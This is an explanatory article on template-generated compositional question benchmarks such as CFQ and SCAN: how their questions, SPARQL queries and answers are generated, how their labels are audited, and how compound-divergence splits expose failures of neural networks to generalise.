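# Template-generated compositional question benchmarks: what they measure and how their quality is audited

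## What these question sets are and what an audit of them checks

A template-generated compositional question benchmark is a set of questions that a computer program writes by combining grammar rules with facts from a database. Researchers use these sets to test whether a machine-learning model can handle new combinations of parts it has already seen individually. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a set of 239,357 English questions about films, the people who make them and the companies that employ those people.

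One CFQ question reads "Did Agustin Almodovar executive produce Deadfall", and the stored answer is "No". CFQ also stores a formal query for it:

```
SELECT count(*) WHERE {
  ns:m.04lhs01 ns:film.producer.films_executive_produced ns:m.0gx0plf
}
```

The query runs on Freebase, a public knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as a director, the relation "directed" and a film. The middle line of the query is a triple. The code `m.04lhs01` stands for Almodóvar, `m.0gx0plf` for *Deadfall*, and the long name between them is the relation "executive produced". The first line is an instruction to count the matching triples in Freebase. There are none, so the answer is "No".

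The queries are written in SPARQL, which uses a variable for anything a question leaves unknown. A variable starts with a question mark and can match any node in the data, according to a tutorial by the web standards body W3C (2008). Nearly half of CFQ's questions are open ones that need a variable for the answer itself. Google's blog post announcing CFQ, *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2020), gives the example "What did Commerzbank acquire?", which has two correct answers, Eurohypo and Dresdner Bank.

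Semantic parsing is the task of translating a question into such a query. Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, define it a little more widely, as mapping text to a representation of its meaning. Keysers and colleagues set their models this task, but simplified it by replacing names with placeholders, so that a model's score would not depend on recognising names or copying Freebase codes. Hugging Face's download page for the data, *Compositional Freebase Questions*, shows a typical result: "Did a person marry a cinematographer, influence M1, and influence M2". The matching query sets six conditions on two unknowns, and leaving out any one of them changes the question. The first unknown must be a person, have influenced M1, have influenced M2 and be married to the second. The second must be a cinematographer,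 and the last line of the query requires the two to be different.

A question's label is the correct output stored for it. CFQ has two labels per question, a query label and an answer label, and much of the disagreement about the quality of such sets arises because some auditors check the query labels and others check the answer labels.

### New combinations of known parts

Compositional generalisation means handling a new combination after seeing each of its parts in training. People who learn an invented verb, "to dax", easily understand "dax twice". Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested neural networks for this ability with SCAN, a data set of short commands and the action sequences that carry them out. "Jump" becomes JUMP, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK, and "jump opposite left" becomes two left turns and a jump. A grammar with 13 words produces 20,910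 commands, each with exactly one correct output.

In the experiment closest to the "dax" case, the training data included "jump" only as a single-word command, which made up about a tenth of all training presentations. For the other actions, the data included every command, simple and composed, such as "walk", "walk twice" and "run opposite left". The test consisted of the composed commands for "jump". A learner that knows "jump" and understands what "twice" does to "walk" can carry out "jump twice". Lake and Baroni trained 180 configurations of the recurrent networks that were then standard, and the best got 1.2% of the test commands right.

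An ordinary random split would have hidden this failure, because it draws the training and test items from the same shuffled pool. When Lake and Baroni split SCAN this way, keeping 80% for training, their best network scored 99.8%. Each test command was new as a whole but made of pieces that had appeared in training. For example, the command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" appeared only in the test set, but each half of it occurred 83 times in training, combined with other phrases. Even with only 2% of the commands in training, little in the test set was new. Every test command without an "and" or "after" also appeared in the training data, eight times on average, and the network still got about 54% of the test set right. A high score on such a split shows that a model can combine familiar stretches of text, but not whether it has learned the rule.

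It is also hard to define what counts as a new combination. When Lake and Baroni repeated the "jump" experiment with "turn left" as the isolated command, the best network reached 90.3%, probably because the action for turning left also occurs inside commands such as "walk left", so the training data carried indirect evidence about how it combines. Accuracy on "jump" also rose when they added a few composed "jump" commands to training, reaching 38.3% with eight of them and 88.4% with 32. SCAN's language is also tiny, and Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) argued in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation at all.

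CFQ was an attempt to run the same kind of test on something closer to real English. If the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", a suitable test question is "Who produced Inception?", because its parts are familiar but their combination is new. Keysers and colleagues choose their splits using compound divergence, a measure of how much the combinations in the two sets differ. Three types of network that scored above 95% on a random split of CFQ averaged below 20% on the splits with the most new combinations.

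### Why a program writes the questions, and what that costs

The usual alternative to generating questions with a program is to pay people to write them. Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) compared the two methods for school mathematics in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* and chose the program. They wrote that crowdsourced questions are more varied in their language and problems, but difficult to collect and validate at scale.

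CFQ is about fifty times larger than WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP), a widely used set that also draws on Freebase. WebQSP starts from questions that earlier researchers collected through Google's search suggestions. Yih and colleagues recruited five annotators who knew Freebase well to write queries for them, and ended up with 4,737 questions with queries. Human labelling also produces errors. Yih and colleagues rechecked 50 of the original questions, for which crowd workers had looked up the answers, and found the answers completely correct for only 66%. An expert who wrote queries through a purpose-built interface reached 94% and took 21 seconds per question.

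Generating questions with a program also let Keysers and colleagues decide in advance which constructions to include and make sure that each name refers to exactly one entity, so no question depends on knowing which of two people is meant.

For a test of compositional generalisation, the strongest reason to generate questions by program is that the program can record how it built each one. Each CFQ item comes with the list of generation rules that produced it and a tree showing how they fit together. Researchers can use this record to compute exactly which combinations occur in training and which occur only in the test. A large question set does not necessarily allow this. ComplexWebQuestions, another Freebase set, has 34,689 questions, but people reworded them by hand after a program assembled them, and Keysers and colleagues judged that it would be hard to recover a consistent account of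 how each one is built.

The first drawback is unnatural language. A program that can attach any role to any noun will produce "Who was Lost Boys: The Thirst's prequel's sequel's art director?", a grammatical question that has an answer but that nobody would ask. Saxton and colleagues acknowledged that a model trained on their generated mathematics questions would be unlikely to do well in a real exam, because the wording varies too little. They valued the data as a unit test, a check on one component, for models built to take such exams.

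The other drawback is dependence on the database. A generated question can only be as sensible as the facts behind it, and those facts go out of date. Freebase has had no maintenance since 2016, and Wikidata, which volunteers still update, has taken its place. *Compositional Generalization in Multilingual Semantic Parsing over Wikidata* (2021) explains that a later team could not rerun CFQ's generator on Wikidata because Keysers and colleagues had not released the grammar, and it was too complex to reconstruct. The team instead converted the finished queries, without a complete mapping between the two databases. Without the grammar, anyone who finds a fault in CFQ today can correct or delete items but cannot fix the rule that produced them.

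### Three properties of a good item

In a manual audit, people read a sample of items and judge each one against stated criteria. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) manually audited 16 question sets, including CFQ and WebQSP, with two annotators for every item. They checked whether the stored answer was correct, whether the question was clear and appropriate, and whether the query was faithful to the question. For generated questions, it helps to use slightly different criteria and check whether each item is natural, answerable and correctly labelled.

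A natural question reads like normal language. The CFQ question "Was Kumudu Munasinghe a Dutch film producer's country of nationality's employee?" does not. Keysers and colleagues trace the oddity to Freebase, which uses a single entry for a country and its government, so a country can employ people. The query expresses the question correctly and the answer is a plain yes or no. Only the English is wrong, because the program that generated it used Freebase's representation of countries.

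An answerable question has a determinate answer. Zhang and colleagues found "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?" in WebQSP. No list of facts could answer it, because a good reply depends on the day, the children and the parent's taste. A query for the city's tourist attractions would return results, but that wouldn't make the question answerable. An ambiguous question also lacks a determinate answer. "What does George Wilson do for a living?", also from WebQSP, could refer to several athletes, a comic-strip neighbour or a character in *The Great Gatsby*.

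Some questions have a determinate answer that the database does not contain, so annotators need to agree on what counts as answerable. Yih and colleagues counted a question as answerable only if a SPARQL query on Freebase could answer it. They set aside 1,073 of 5,810 questions (18.5%). Some were unclear ("where did romans go?"), and others were a poor match for Freebase ("where to watch tv online for free in canada?"). The Atlanta question still passed this strict test, which suggests that much depends on the individual annotator.

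An item is correctly labelled if its stored output is right. WebQSP's "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" is natural and answerable, but its stored answer is 2005, a year rather than a place.

An item can have several faults at once. One ComplexWebQuestions question asks about the time zone of a place whose time zone is Central Western, so it contains its own answer, and its stored answers are three forms of government. A single percentage of "correct" items combines these faults, although their effects differ. An unnatural question can still measure whether a model handles new combinations, but a wrong label penalises a model that answers correctly.

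### A wrong query and a wrong answer

In sets like CFQ and WebQSP, the answer label comes from running the query on the database, so the query label and the answer label can be wrong independently.

A query label is wrong when it does not express the question. The Andy Murray item is probably a case of this. Yih and colleagues computed WebQSP's answers from its queries, so a year in place of a town suggests that the query follows the wrong relation. Similar mistakes are common in SQL, the query language for ordinary tables. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports annotation errors in 263 of 498 items (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev, a set of questions with SQL queries that people wrote. In some, the query lacks a condition that the question states. In others, the comparison is slightly wrong. For example, the question specifies values strictly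 greater than 100, but the query also includes 100. If no row in the table equals 100, the faulty query still returns the right answer, and an auditor who checks only answers would pass it.

In the reverse case, the query is correct but a fact it needs is false, outdated or missing from the database. CFQ includes "Did Wallace Stevens influence Levi Seeley's spouse and parent?", a question that could arise only because Freebase records some people as both spouse and parent of the same person. Keysers and colleagues regard the query as correct and the data as mistaken. WebQSP's answer to "Who is the president of Peru now?" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. Yih and colleagues cited such changes as a reason to store queries, which can be run again on updated facts. Updated databases can still have gaps. In one example from *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and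 Knowledge Graphs* (2026), a model identified the right book in a question about the publisher of *Writers & Lovers*, but its query returned nothing because Wikidata listed no publisher.

A query label can also fail to run. *GGC* (2026) describes a method for correcting model-written queries and tests it on SciQA, a set of questions about scientific literature. It reports that 43 of the 513 stored queries in the test set did not execute in its setup, so it excluded those items from its error analysis.

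How much each kind of error matters depends on the scoring. Most experiments on CFQ use exact match, which accepts a model's output only if it is the same string as the labeled query. False facts in Freebase don't distort these scores, because the model never has to produce the answer. They do distort scores in question-answering tests, where exact match can also reject correct answers. For example, WebQSP's label for "What is the Australian dollar called?" is "AUD", so a model that replies "Australian dollar" gets no credit.

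The audits differ in the same way. Keysers and colleagues checked CFQ by hand and reported on whether each question had the semantically correct query. Zhang and colleagues put the factual correctness of the answer first. A question based on a marriage that never took place can pass the first check and fail the second.

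## How rules produce a question, its query and its answer

CFQ's generator has 443 rules, and even a question as short as "Who directed [entity]?" uses 36 of them. Keysers and colleagues print those 36 in an appendix. Most of the other rules are unpublished, so this is the question for which an outsider can follow the generator from beginning to end. The rules are of four kinds:

| Kind of rule | Total | Used for "Who directed [entity]?" | What it does |
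|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 211 | 10 | Writes the words and a formula for their meaning |
| Inference | 17 | 5 | Simplifies the formula |
| Resolution | 21 | 12 | Turns the formula into SPARQL |
| Knowledge | 194 | 9 | Supplies facts that other rules need, such as Freebase's name for a relation |

The rules also serve as the atoms in experiments on new combinations, so Keysers and colleagues kept their number small and made each one behave the same way wherever it applies.

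### From an empty sentence to a SPARQL query

The program starts with a symbol that stands for a whole sentence and searches at random for rules that can expand it. To produce "Who directed [entity]?", one rule turns the sentence into a question that starts with a question word, and another divides the question into that word and a verb phrase. Further rules divide the verb phrase into a verb and an object, until only "who", "directed" and the placeholder "[entity]" remain. Rules can also set conditions, such as the rule for "directed", which requires a person as the subject and a film as the object.

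The program then works back through the same rules, from the words up, to build a logical form, a formula for the question's meaning that is independent of both English and SPARQL. "Who" contributes the concept of a person, "directed" that of directing a film, and "[entity]" a variable, `?E1`. At first the formula follows the grammar of the sentence, describing a person who is the subject of an act of directing whose object is `?E1`.

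Inference rules replace these grammatical roles with roles in film-making. The subject of "directed" is the one who acts, and the one who acts in directing a film is its director. In the same way, the object becomes the thing acted on, and then the directed film. One more inference rule removes the act of directing and connects the director straight to the film:

```
Person ⊓ ∃RolePair(FilmDirector, DirectedFilm).Entity(?E1)
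```

The symbol ⊓ means "and" and ∃ means "there is", so the formula describes a person who is the director of `?E1`. This step keeps the number of rules down because the formula doesn't depend on word order. A passive phrase such as "was directed by" needs its own grammar rules, but the same resolution rules can handle both the active and passive versions.

The resolution rules now translate the formula piece by piece. One writes the outer frame of the query, another splits the formula at each "and" into separate lines, and others translate the lines:

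```
SELECT DISTINCT ?x0 WHERE {
  ?x0 a ns:people.person .
  ?x0 ns:film.director.film ?E1
}
```

In SPARQL, `a` is shorthand for "is of the type". Both Freebase names come from knowledge rules. One rule pairs the concept of a person with `people.person`, and the other pairs the roles of director and directed film with `film.director.film`.

The program makes random choices mainly in the grammar stage. Keysers and colleagues designed the resolution rules so that a question can lead to only one query, apart from the order of its lines. The program then sorts the lines alphabetically and renumbers the variables. Without a fixed order, two queries with the same meaning could fail an exact match because their lines were ordered differently.

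### Filling in the names

The question is not yet about a particular film. Grounding replaces the placeholder with a real entity. The program runs the query on Freebase and collects the combinations of entities that satisfy it. If there are none, it drops the question, because Keysers and colleagues took an empty result as a sign that the question was unnatural. Otherwise it picks one combination at random. An open question therefore always has at least one answer, and a yes/no question starts out with the answer "Yes".

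To get "No" answers, the program makes a second version of each yes/no question by swapping in entities from another combination that satisfied the query. For example, if one producer made film A and another made film B, asking whether the first producer made film B gives a plausible question whose answer is probably "No". If no such swap works, the program uses a more general replacement. It then keeps one of the two versions at random, so that a model cannot guess the answer from the way the question is built. This gives a nearly even split of 65,092 "Yes" questions and 65,479 "No" questions.

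### A missing fact counts as a "No"

The stored "No" for the question about Agustín Almodóvar and *Deadfall* means only that Freebase has no matching triple. Freebase would also lack the triple if he had produced the film but nobody had entered the fact. CFQ's "No" answers therefore rely on the closed-world assumption, that anything absent from the database is false. About 27% of CFQ's items (65,479) depend on this assumption.

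Not every system can make this assumption. Talmor and Berant (2018), in *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions*, built a model that answers questions through web search and noted that questions such as "What countries are not in the OECD?" are hard for it. A country's absence from a web page about the OECD does not show that the country is not a member. A database with gaps has the same problem, although its query returns a definite zero.

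The number of CFQ's "No" answers that are false in reality is probably much smaller than 65,479, because two entities from different combinations will seldom be related in the way the question asks. A wrong "No" is even less likely when a question has several conditions, since all of them would have to hold in reality. The risk is greatest for relations that nobody records completely, such as who influenced whom. CFQ has many questions about influence, and a "No" to one of them means little more than that Freebase has no such entry.

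Missing facts affect open questions too, but there they make the answer incomplete. The stored answer to "What did Commerzbank acquire?" lists the acquisitions in Freebase, so it leaves out any acquired bank that Freebase omits. The effect can be large in other sets that use Freebase. In one of them, GrailQA, Zhang and colleagues found the question "What fossil specimen dates from the Eocene?" with a single fossil primate, *Darwinius masillae*, as its answer, though many other fossils date from that epoch. Missing facts do not make "yes" answers wrong, since each one rests on facts that are in the database, but those facts can be false.

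### Which questions stay in the set

Some questions have an answer in Freebase but make little sense. An automatic filter removes questions such as "Was Strange Days directed by a female person whose gender is female?" CFQ's records leave out the filtering rules because a model does not need to recognise odd questions, so an auditor can see which questions passed the filter but not which ones it was meant to remove. One that passed is "Was MAN SE's French male German employee's employer Sulzer?"

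The grammar can generate infinitely many questions, so Keysers and colleagues first generated a large random sample. From this they selected a subset that made the mix of rule combinations as varied as possible, measured by entropy, which is high when many different combinations occur about equally often.

They also wanted an even spread from simple to complex questions, and measured complexity by the number of rule applications used to produce a question. "What did Commerzbank acquire?" is at level 10, while a question at level 50 asks whether a screenwriter's parent executive-produced, edited, directed and wrote five named films. They selected questions from the lowest level upward, capping the number at each level and limiting the highest level, to keep the questions relatively natural.

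This selection makes rare rules more common and common rules rarer than they would be in a random sample, which is useful for testing combinations. It also makes CFQ unlike any collection of questions that people ask. Apart from "Yes" and "No", its most frequent answer is *Promises Written in Water*, a little-known film by Vincent Gallo, which is the answer to 1,581 questions. Gallo is the answer to 907, and Steven Spielberg to 369. A likely reason is that many of the questions list several roles at once, such as "star, director, writer, executive producer, and art director", and only a film that one person made almost alone can satisfy a query like that.

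CFQ has 239,357 questions but 228,149 different queries, because some questions with different wording share a query. Replacing the names of entities and relations with blanks leaves 34,921 query patterns, compared with 2,474 for ComplexWebQuestions and 240 for WebQSP. The number of patterns describes CFQ's variety better than the number of questions, which Keysers and colleagues could have made almost arbitrarily large by repeating each question with other names. They instead used at most one set of names per question pattern.

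### What the construction guarantees

If the program works as designed, the same rules produce each question and its query, and each answer agrees with Freebase.

The second guarantee holds only for one version of the database. This causes little trouble for CFQ, because Freebase no longer changes. Wikidata does change, which affects *LC-QuAD 2.0*, a set of 30,000 questions whose queries run on it. *Modern Baselines for SPARQL Semantic Parsing* (2022) reports that the original copy of the database was no longer online, so its experiments used a copy from October 2021. On that copy, only 4,211 of the 6,046 stored test queries (about 70%) still produced a valid response.

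An answer can match the database and still be false. Trivedi et al. (2017), in their paper on the first version of LC-QuAD, warned that inconsistent or meaningless triples can produce nonsensical questions. They reduced the problem by allowing only 615 relations from their database, which excluded links to thumbnails and other housekeeping data. This list does not remove false statements that use a permitted relation, such as one that names the wrong director for a film.

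The generated questions may also read unnaturally, because grounding checks only that some combination of entities satisfies the query, and the filter catches only the kinds of oddity its designers anticipated.

The procedure also cannot show that the rules are right. CFQ's query for "parent" accepts any of three Freebase relations, which cover the children of a person, the children of a fictional character and the subsidiaries of an organisation. This is reasonable, since English also uses "parent" for companies, but it is a human decision that affects every question about parents.

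If a rule like this were wrong, the same error would appear in every question that used it, in both the training and test sets. A model would then get full marks for learning the faulty rule and lose points for translating the English correctly. CFQ scores could not reveal the fault, so someone has to read the questions next to their queries.

### When people reword the questions

Several question sets generate the queries automatically but rely on people for the English wording. Trivedi and colleagues filled 38 SPARQL templates with data from DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia, and filled matching English templates with the names of the same relations. Some names are nouns, like "president", and others are phrases, like "born in", so the drafts were often ungrammatical. Three of the researchers corrected them by hand, which took about 48 seconds per question, compared with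 about 94 seconds to write a question from the query alone.

To build ComplexWebQuestions, Talmor and Berant took questions from WebQSP that already had queries, added a condition to each query and attached a matching phrase to the question, using 687 templates. One draft read "What movies have robert pattinson starred in and that was produced by Erwin Stoff?" One of about 200 paid online crowd workers rewrote it as "Which Robert Pattinson film was produced by Erwin Stoff?" The rewrite is better English and still matches the query.

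Rewording can also break the match between a question and its query. Another ComplexWebQuestions item, which Zhang and colleagues list as ill-formed, asks which author wrote editions of "Notes from My Travels 's husband", and its stored answer is Brad Pitt. Angelina Jolie wrote *Notes from My Travels* and was married to Pitt, so the query presumably looks up the husband of the book's author. The worker seems to have read "'s husband" as part of the title. The answer fits the query, but the question names a book that does not exist.

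Other changes are less obvious. One draft combined "what to do and see in vienna austria" with a condition that the building has 50 floors, and the worker wrote "What building in Vienna, Austria has 50 floors?" The new question covers every building in the city, not only sights for visitors. Talmor and Berant examined 100 reworded questions and found that workers had left words out of 27% and added new ones to 29%. Most such changes are probably harmless, because a shorter sentence can express the same conditions, but any of them could drop a condition that is still in the query.

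All these sets therefore have a checking step:

| Set | Questions | Who rewords the draft | Who checks the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexWebQuestions | 34,689 | Crowd workers | One or two other workers |
| LC-QuAD 1.0 | 5,000 | Three of the researchers | An independent reviewer |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | 30,000 | Crowd workers, in two rounds | Crowd workers |
| GrailQA | 64,331 | Crowd workers | About four other workers |
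| KQA Pro | 117,970 | Crowd workers | Five other workers |

GrailQA has the most thorough procedure, and Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond I.I.D.*, also measured the errors that remained. A graduate student first judged whether each generated query matched a question a real person might ask, and 86.5% passed. A student then wrote a plain question for each query, another student checked it, and crowd workers reworded it in various ways. Other workers judged each wording, and the 17.4% with less than 75% approval for meaning or less than 60% for fluency were discarded.

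Gu and colleagues checked a sample of 100 queries and found three where the student's question did not match the query, mostly because the student had misread the direction of a relation. Of 576 wordings by crowd workers, 12 did not match the student's question. Gu and colleagues put the overall error rate at 5.6%. These individual mistakes vary from one question to the next, whereas a mistake about direction in CFQ's rules would affect every question with that relation.

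*KQA Pro* (Cao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) set a looser limit and rejected a wording if more than two of five workers said it had changed the meaning. *LC-QuAD 2.0* (Dubey, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) asked workers whether two versions of a question had the same meaning, and also measured their similarity with a language model. The average similarity was between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means identical. This suggests that most wordings stayed on topic, but a high average would not reveal a single missing condition or reversed relation.

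Some of these procedures also push workers to depart from the machine's draft. Talmor and Berant paid a bonus for wordings that differed a lot from it, and Cao and colleagues rejected those too close to it. Both teams wanted variety, so that a model could not succeed by learning a few fixed phrases. But the wording closest to the draft often preserves the query best.

Even after this work the English is not always natural. Linjordet and Balog (2022), in *Would You Ask it that Way?*, point out that the person who words the question is usually not the person who devised the query, and may not know the subject. They asked crowd workers to rate and improve 250 questions from each of three sets. The workers produced new versions of 211 of the GrailQA questions and 150 of those from LC-QuAD 2.0, although people had already reworded both sets. They also produced new versions of 180 questions from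 DBNQA, which a program generates by filling templates taken from existing questions, with no rewording afterwards. The task asked for a better version, which probably raised all three figures, but they are no evidence that a round of rewording reliably produces natural questions.

After rewording, the rules that generated a question also no longer match its final wording, so GrailQA defines new combinations by the query instead. A question counts as compositional if the training set covers every relation, class and function in its query, but not that arrangement of them. The wording can vary independently of the query, so a model may fail on such a question because of the new combination or because of an unfamiliar phrase.

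## Experiments that control how new the combinations are

Because CFQ records the rules behind each question, researchers can choose how much the combinations in the training and test sets differ, rather than only holding back a single word, as Lake and Baroni did with "jump". Keysers and colleagues call this method distribution-based compositionality assessment. It uses two numbers, each between 0 and 1. Atom divergence compares how often each rule occurs in the two sets, and compound divergence compares how often each combination of rules occurs.

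A suitable split has low atom divergence and high compound divergence, so the parts appear about as often in training as in the test and only their combinations are new. For example, a model could be trained on the earlier questions, "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Each set has one "who" question, one "did" question, one use of "direct" and one of "produce", so the atoms match exactly. But neither verb appears with the same type of question in both sets. If these pairings of verb and question type are the only compounds, atom divergence is 0 and compound divergence is 1.

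SCAN's "jump" test is less well controlled by this standard. Its atom divergence is 0.08, because "jump" appears in only one training command but in every test command. A model that fails may have seen too little of the word. Keysers and colleagues also noticed that the "turn left" test, on which networks did much better, has a slightly lower atom divergence (0.07) and a lower compound divergence. The "turn left" test also keeps 94% of SCAN for training, compared with 63% for "jump".

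### Which combinations count

A compound is any part of the record of how a question's rules fit together, from two neighbouring rules to a much larger group. Even a short question contains a great many compounds, most of which overlap. Keysers and colleagues therefore generated a large subset of the possible compounds, weighted each one in every question where it occurs, and kept those with the highest total weight.

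The weights prevent double counting. If two rules occur together only inside one particular group of five rules, the pair is new to a model whenever the group is, but it adds no further difficulty. The pair therefore gets a weight of 0.

More generally, for each place where a compound occurs in a question, the program lists the larger compounds that contain it there. It picks the one that contains the smaller compound most often across the whole data set, and subtracts that share of the smaller compound's occurrences from 1. A weight of 0.4 means that a single larger compound contains the smaller one in 60% of its occurrences. If the compound occurs several times in the same question, the program keeps the highest result. Compounds that appear in many different surroundings therefore get the highest weights.

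### The two formulas

Both divergences use the Chernoff coefficient, which measures how much two distributions overlap. If p is an item's share of the training set and q its share of the test set, the coefficient multiplies a power of p by a power of q and adds up the results for all items k:

```
C_α(P, Q) = Σ_k  p_k^α × q_k^(1−α)

atom divergence     = 1 − C_0.5 (atoms in training, atoms in test)
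compound divergence = 1 − C_0.1 (compounds in training, compounds in test)
```

The divergence is 0 when the two sets have identical shares, because each product equals p and the products add up to 1. It is 1 when the sets have nothing in common, because every product is 0. Between these extremes, the divergence depends on α.

Suppose there are only two compounds, A and B. A has a share of 0.9 in training and 0.1 in the test, and B has the reverse. With α at 0.5, each compound's product is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1, which is 0.3. The two products add up to a coefficient of 0.6, so the divergence is 1 − 0.6 = 0.40. With α at 0.1, the product for A is 0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9, or about 0.125, and the product for B is 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9, or about 0.722. The coefficient is then 0.847, so the divergence is about 0.15.

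Keysers and colleagues wanted this tolerance for compounds because it matters more whether a compound occurs in training at all than whether its share matches the test. A model that has met B in a tenth of its training data has had plenty of chances to learn it, even if B is nine times as common in the test. The effect is clearer if B's share of the training set shrinks while the test stays the same:

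| Share of B in training | Divergence with α = 0.5 | Divergence with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

With α at 0.1, most of the increase comes when B goes from rare to absent. For atoms, the aim is to match the shares themselves, so 0.5 is the better choice.

The formula for compounds is also asymmetric. If compounds A and B each make up half of the training set and the test contains only A, the divergence is 0.07. If the training set contains only A and the test is half A and half B, it is 0.46. Compounds that appear only in the test therefore raise the divergence much more than compounds that appear only in training. The training shares of the test compounds still have some influence, since halving all of them lowers the coefficient by about 7%.

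### Building the splits

The splitting program starts with empty training and test sets and adds one question at a time, dividing the questions between the sets in the proportion the researchers want. At each step it chooses the question that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It can also remove questions, which makes it less likely to get stuck with a poor early choice. It picks the first question at random, so repeated runs produce different splits with similar divergences.

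To make a maximum compound divergence (MCD) split, this program raises compound divergence as high as it can while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. Keysers and colleagues made three such splits of CFQ, with compound divergences of about 0.7. They used only half of CFQ, with about 96,000 questions for training and about 12,000 each for validation and testing. In informal trials, this gave a good balance between a large training set and a high divergence.

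They compared these splits with older ways of testing for new combinations. A length split trains on short examples and tests on longer ones. For CFQ, the cut-off was seven conditions in the query or 19 words and other smallest units in the question. A pattern split groups together questions or queries that are identical apart from their names, and then assigns whole groups to training or test. This table shows how the splits differ:

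| Split of CFQ | Atom divergence | Compound divergence | Test query patterns also in training | Average query length, training ÷ test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 72.6% | 1.01 |
| Query length | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0% | 0.49 |
| Question length | 0.047 | 0.062 | 28.5% | 0.58 |
| Query pattern | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Question pattern | 0.000 | 0.005 | 63.6% | 1.03 |
| MCD 1 | 0.020 | 0.694 | 7.9% | 0.73 |
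| MCD 2 | 0.020 | 0.713 | 2.3% | 0.84 |
| MCD 3 | 0.020 | 0.704 | 3.4% | 0.81 |

The query-pattern split has a compound divergence of almost 0, even though no query pattern in the test occurs in training. The smaller combinations inside the patterns are about as common in training as in the test. SCAN's random split had the same weakness.

The length splits change the combinations, but they also shift the atoms and make the training queries about half as long as the test queries. A poor score could come from any of these differences. The MCD splits control the atoms much better, but their training queries are still 16% to 27% shorter on average than their test queries.

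Keysers and colleagues print 20 random training questions and 20 random test questions from MCD 1, and the two lists look alike. "Was a founder of IG Port employed by a film producer?" is a training question, and "Was a costume designer's employer Philips High School?" is a test question. Most compounds occur in just one of the two sets, but this can be seen only in the records of the rules.

### Three networks from 2020

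Keysers and colleagues tested three kinds of network that were standard at the time. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time, and theirs had an attention mechanism for looking back at earlier words. A Transformer, the design behind today's language models, relates all the words to one another at once. A Universal Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly instead of a different one at each stage. All three were small by current standards and were trained from scratch on only the data set in question.

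They trained each network five times on each split and scored it by exact match with the stored query, or with the action sequence for SCAN. These were the average scores:

| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, MCD splits | SCAN, random split | SCAN, MCD splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

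They also built splits with intermediate divergences, from 0 to the maximum in steps of 0.1, with at least three splits at each step. Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. On CFQ, compound divergence explained most of the variation in accuracy between splits, with an R² of 0.81 to 0.88 depending on the network, compared with 0.11 to 0.22 for the length ratios. On SCAN, whose grammar has 38 rules, the networks' accuracy stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2, then dropped.

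Comparing R² values probably favours compound divergence somewhat, because most of the splits were designed to cover its whole range. The length ratio varied only as a side effect, and a factor that hardly varies cannot explain much of the variance. Models also did worse on the query-length split than its compound divergence would predict, so length matters at least when the gap is large.

On MCD 1, the networks scored between 29% and 37%, and 68% of their errors were on the same questions. Their wrong queries were about 20% shorter than the correct ones, and the networks left out at least one condition in 43% to 49% of all test questions. One such question was "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for two films. The correct query has five conditions: the person is male, directed M0, directed M1, edited M0 and edited M1.

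The network's query left out the last of these conditions. It checked whether a man had directed both films and edited the first, so it could return "Yes" for someone who never edited the second.

The training data included "direct" 40,616 times and "edit" 31,776 times, but "edit and direct" only 93 times. It had 1,432 "did" questions with two joined verbs and a single object, and 909 with one verb and two joined objects, but none that joined both verbs and objects. Keysers and colleagues argue that a learner able to combine parts should manage the new question from this evidence. Their argument is reasonable, since someone who understands "edit and direct M0" and "edit M0 and M1" would have no trouble with it. All three networks failed on the question in every run.

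### What more training data changes

In the original experiments, the benefit of extra training data had largely levelled off by about 80,000 CFQ questions, which suggested that more data might not be enough. Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *-CFQ* (read "star-CFQ"), tested this with much larger sets, generating almost ten million questions from nearly the same rules. They skipped the step that fills in real names from Freebase because it was too slow. In a separate check on random splits, the Transformer's error followed a similar course with and without that step.

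They trained the same small Transformer on up to about a million questions, for 500,000 steps instead of 35,000, and averaged the results over as many as 36 splits for each setting. The table shows the percentage of test questions it got wrong:

| Compound divergence | 10,314 training questions | 103,132 | 309,395 | 1,031,270 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 58.3% | 32.2% | 13.3% | 4.0% |
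| 0.4 | 83.8% | 60.7% | 35.8% | 22.4% |
| 0.6 | 97.9% | 86.1% | 69.9% | 43.6% |

At a divergence of 0, adding training questions beyond about 60,000 brought little improvement. At 0.6, the error fell only from 97.9% to 86.1% over the first tenfold increase in training set size, and the next tenfold increase halved it. Tsarkov and colleagues call the slow start a warm-up period and found that it lasts longer at higher divergences. An experiment that stopped at 100,000 questions would have covered mostly this period.

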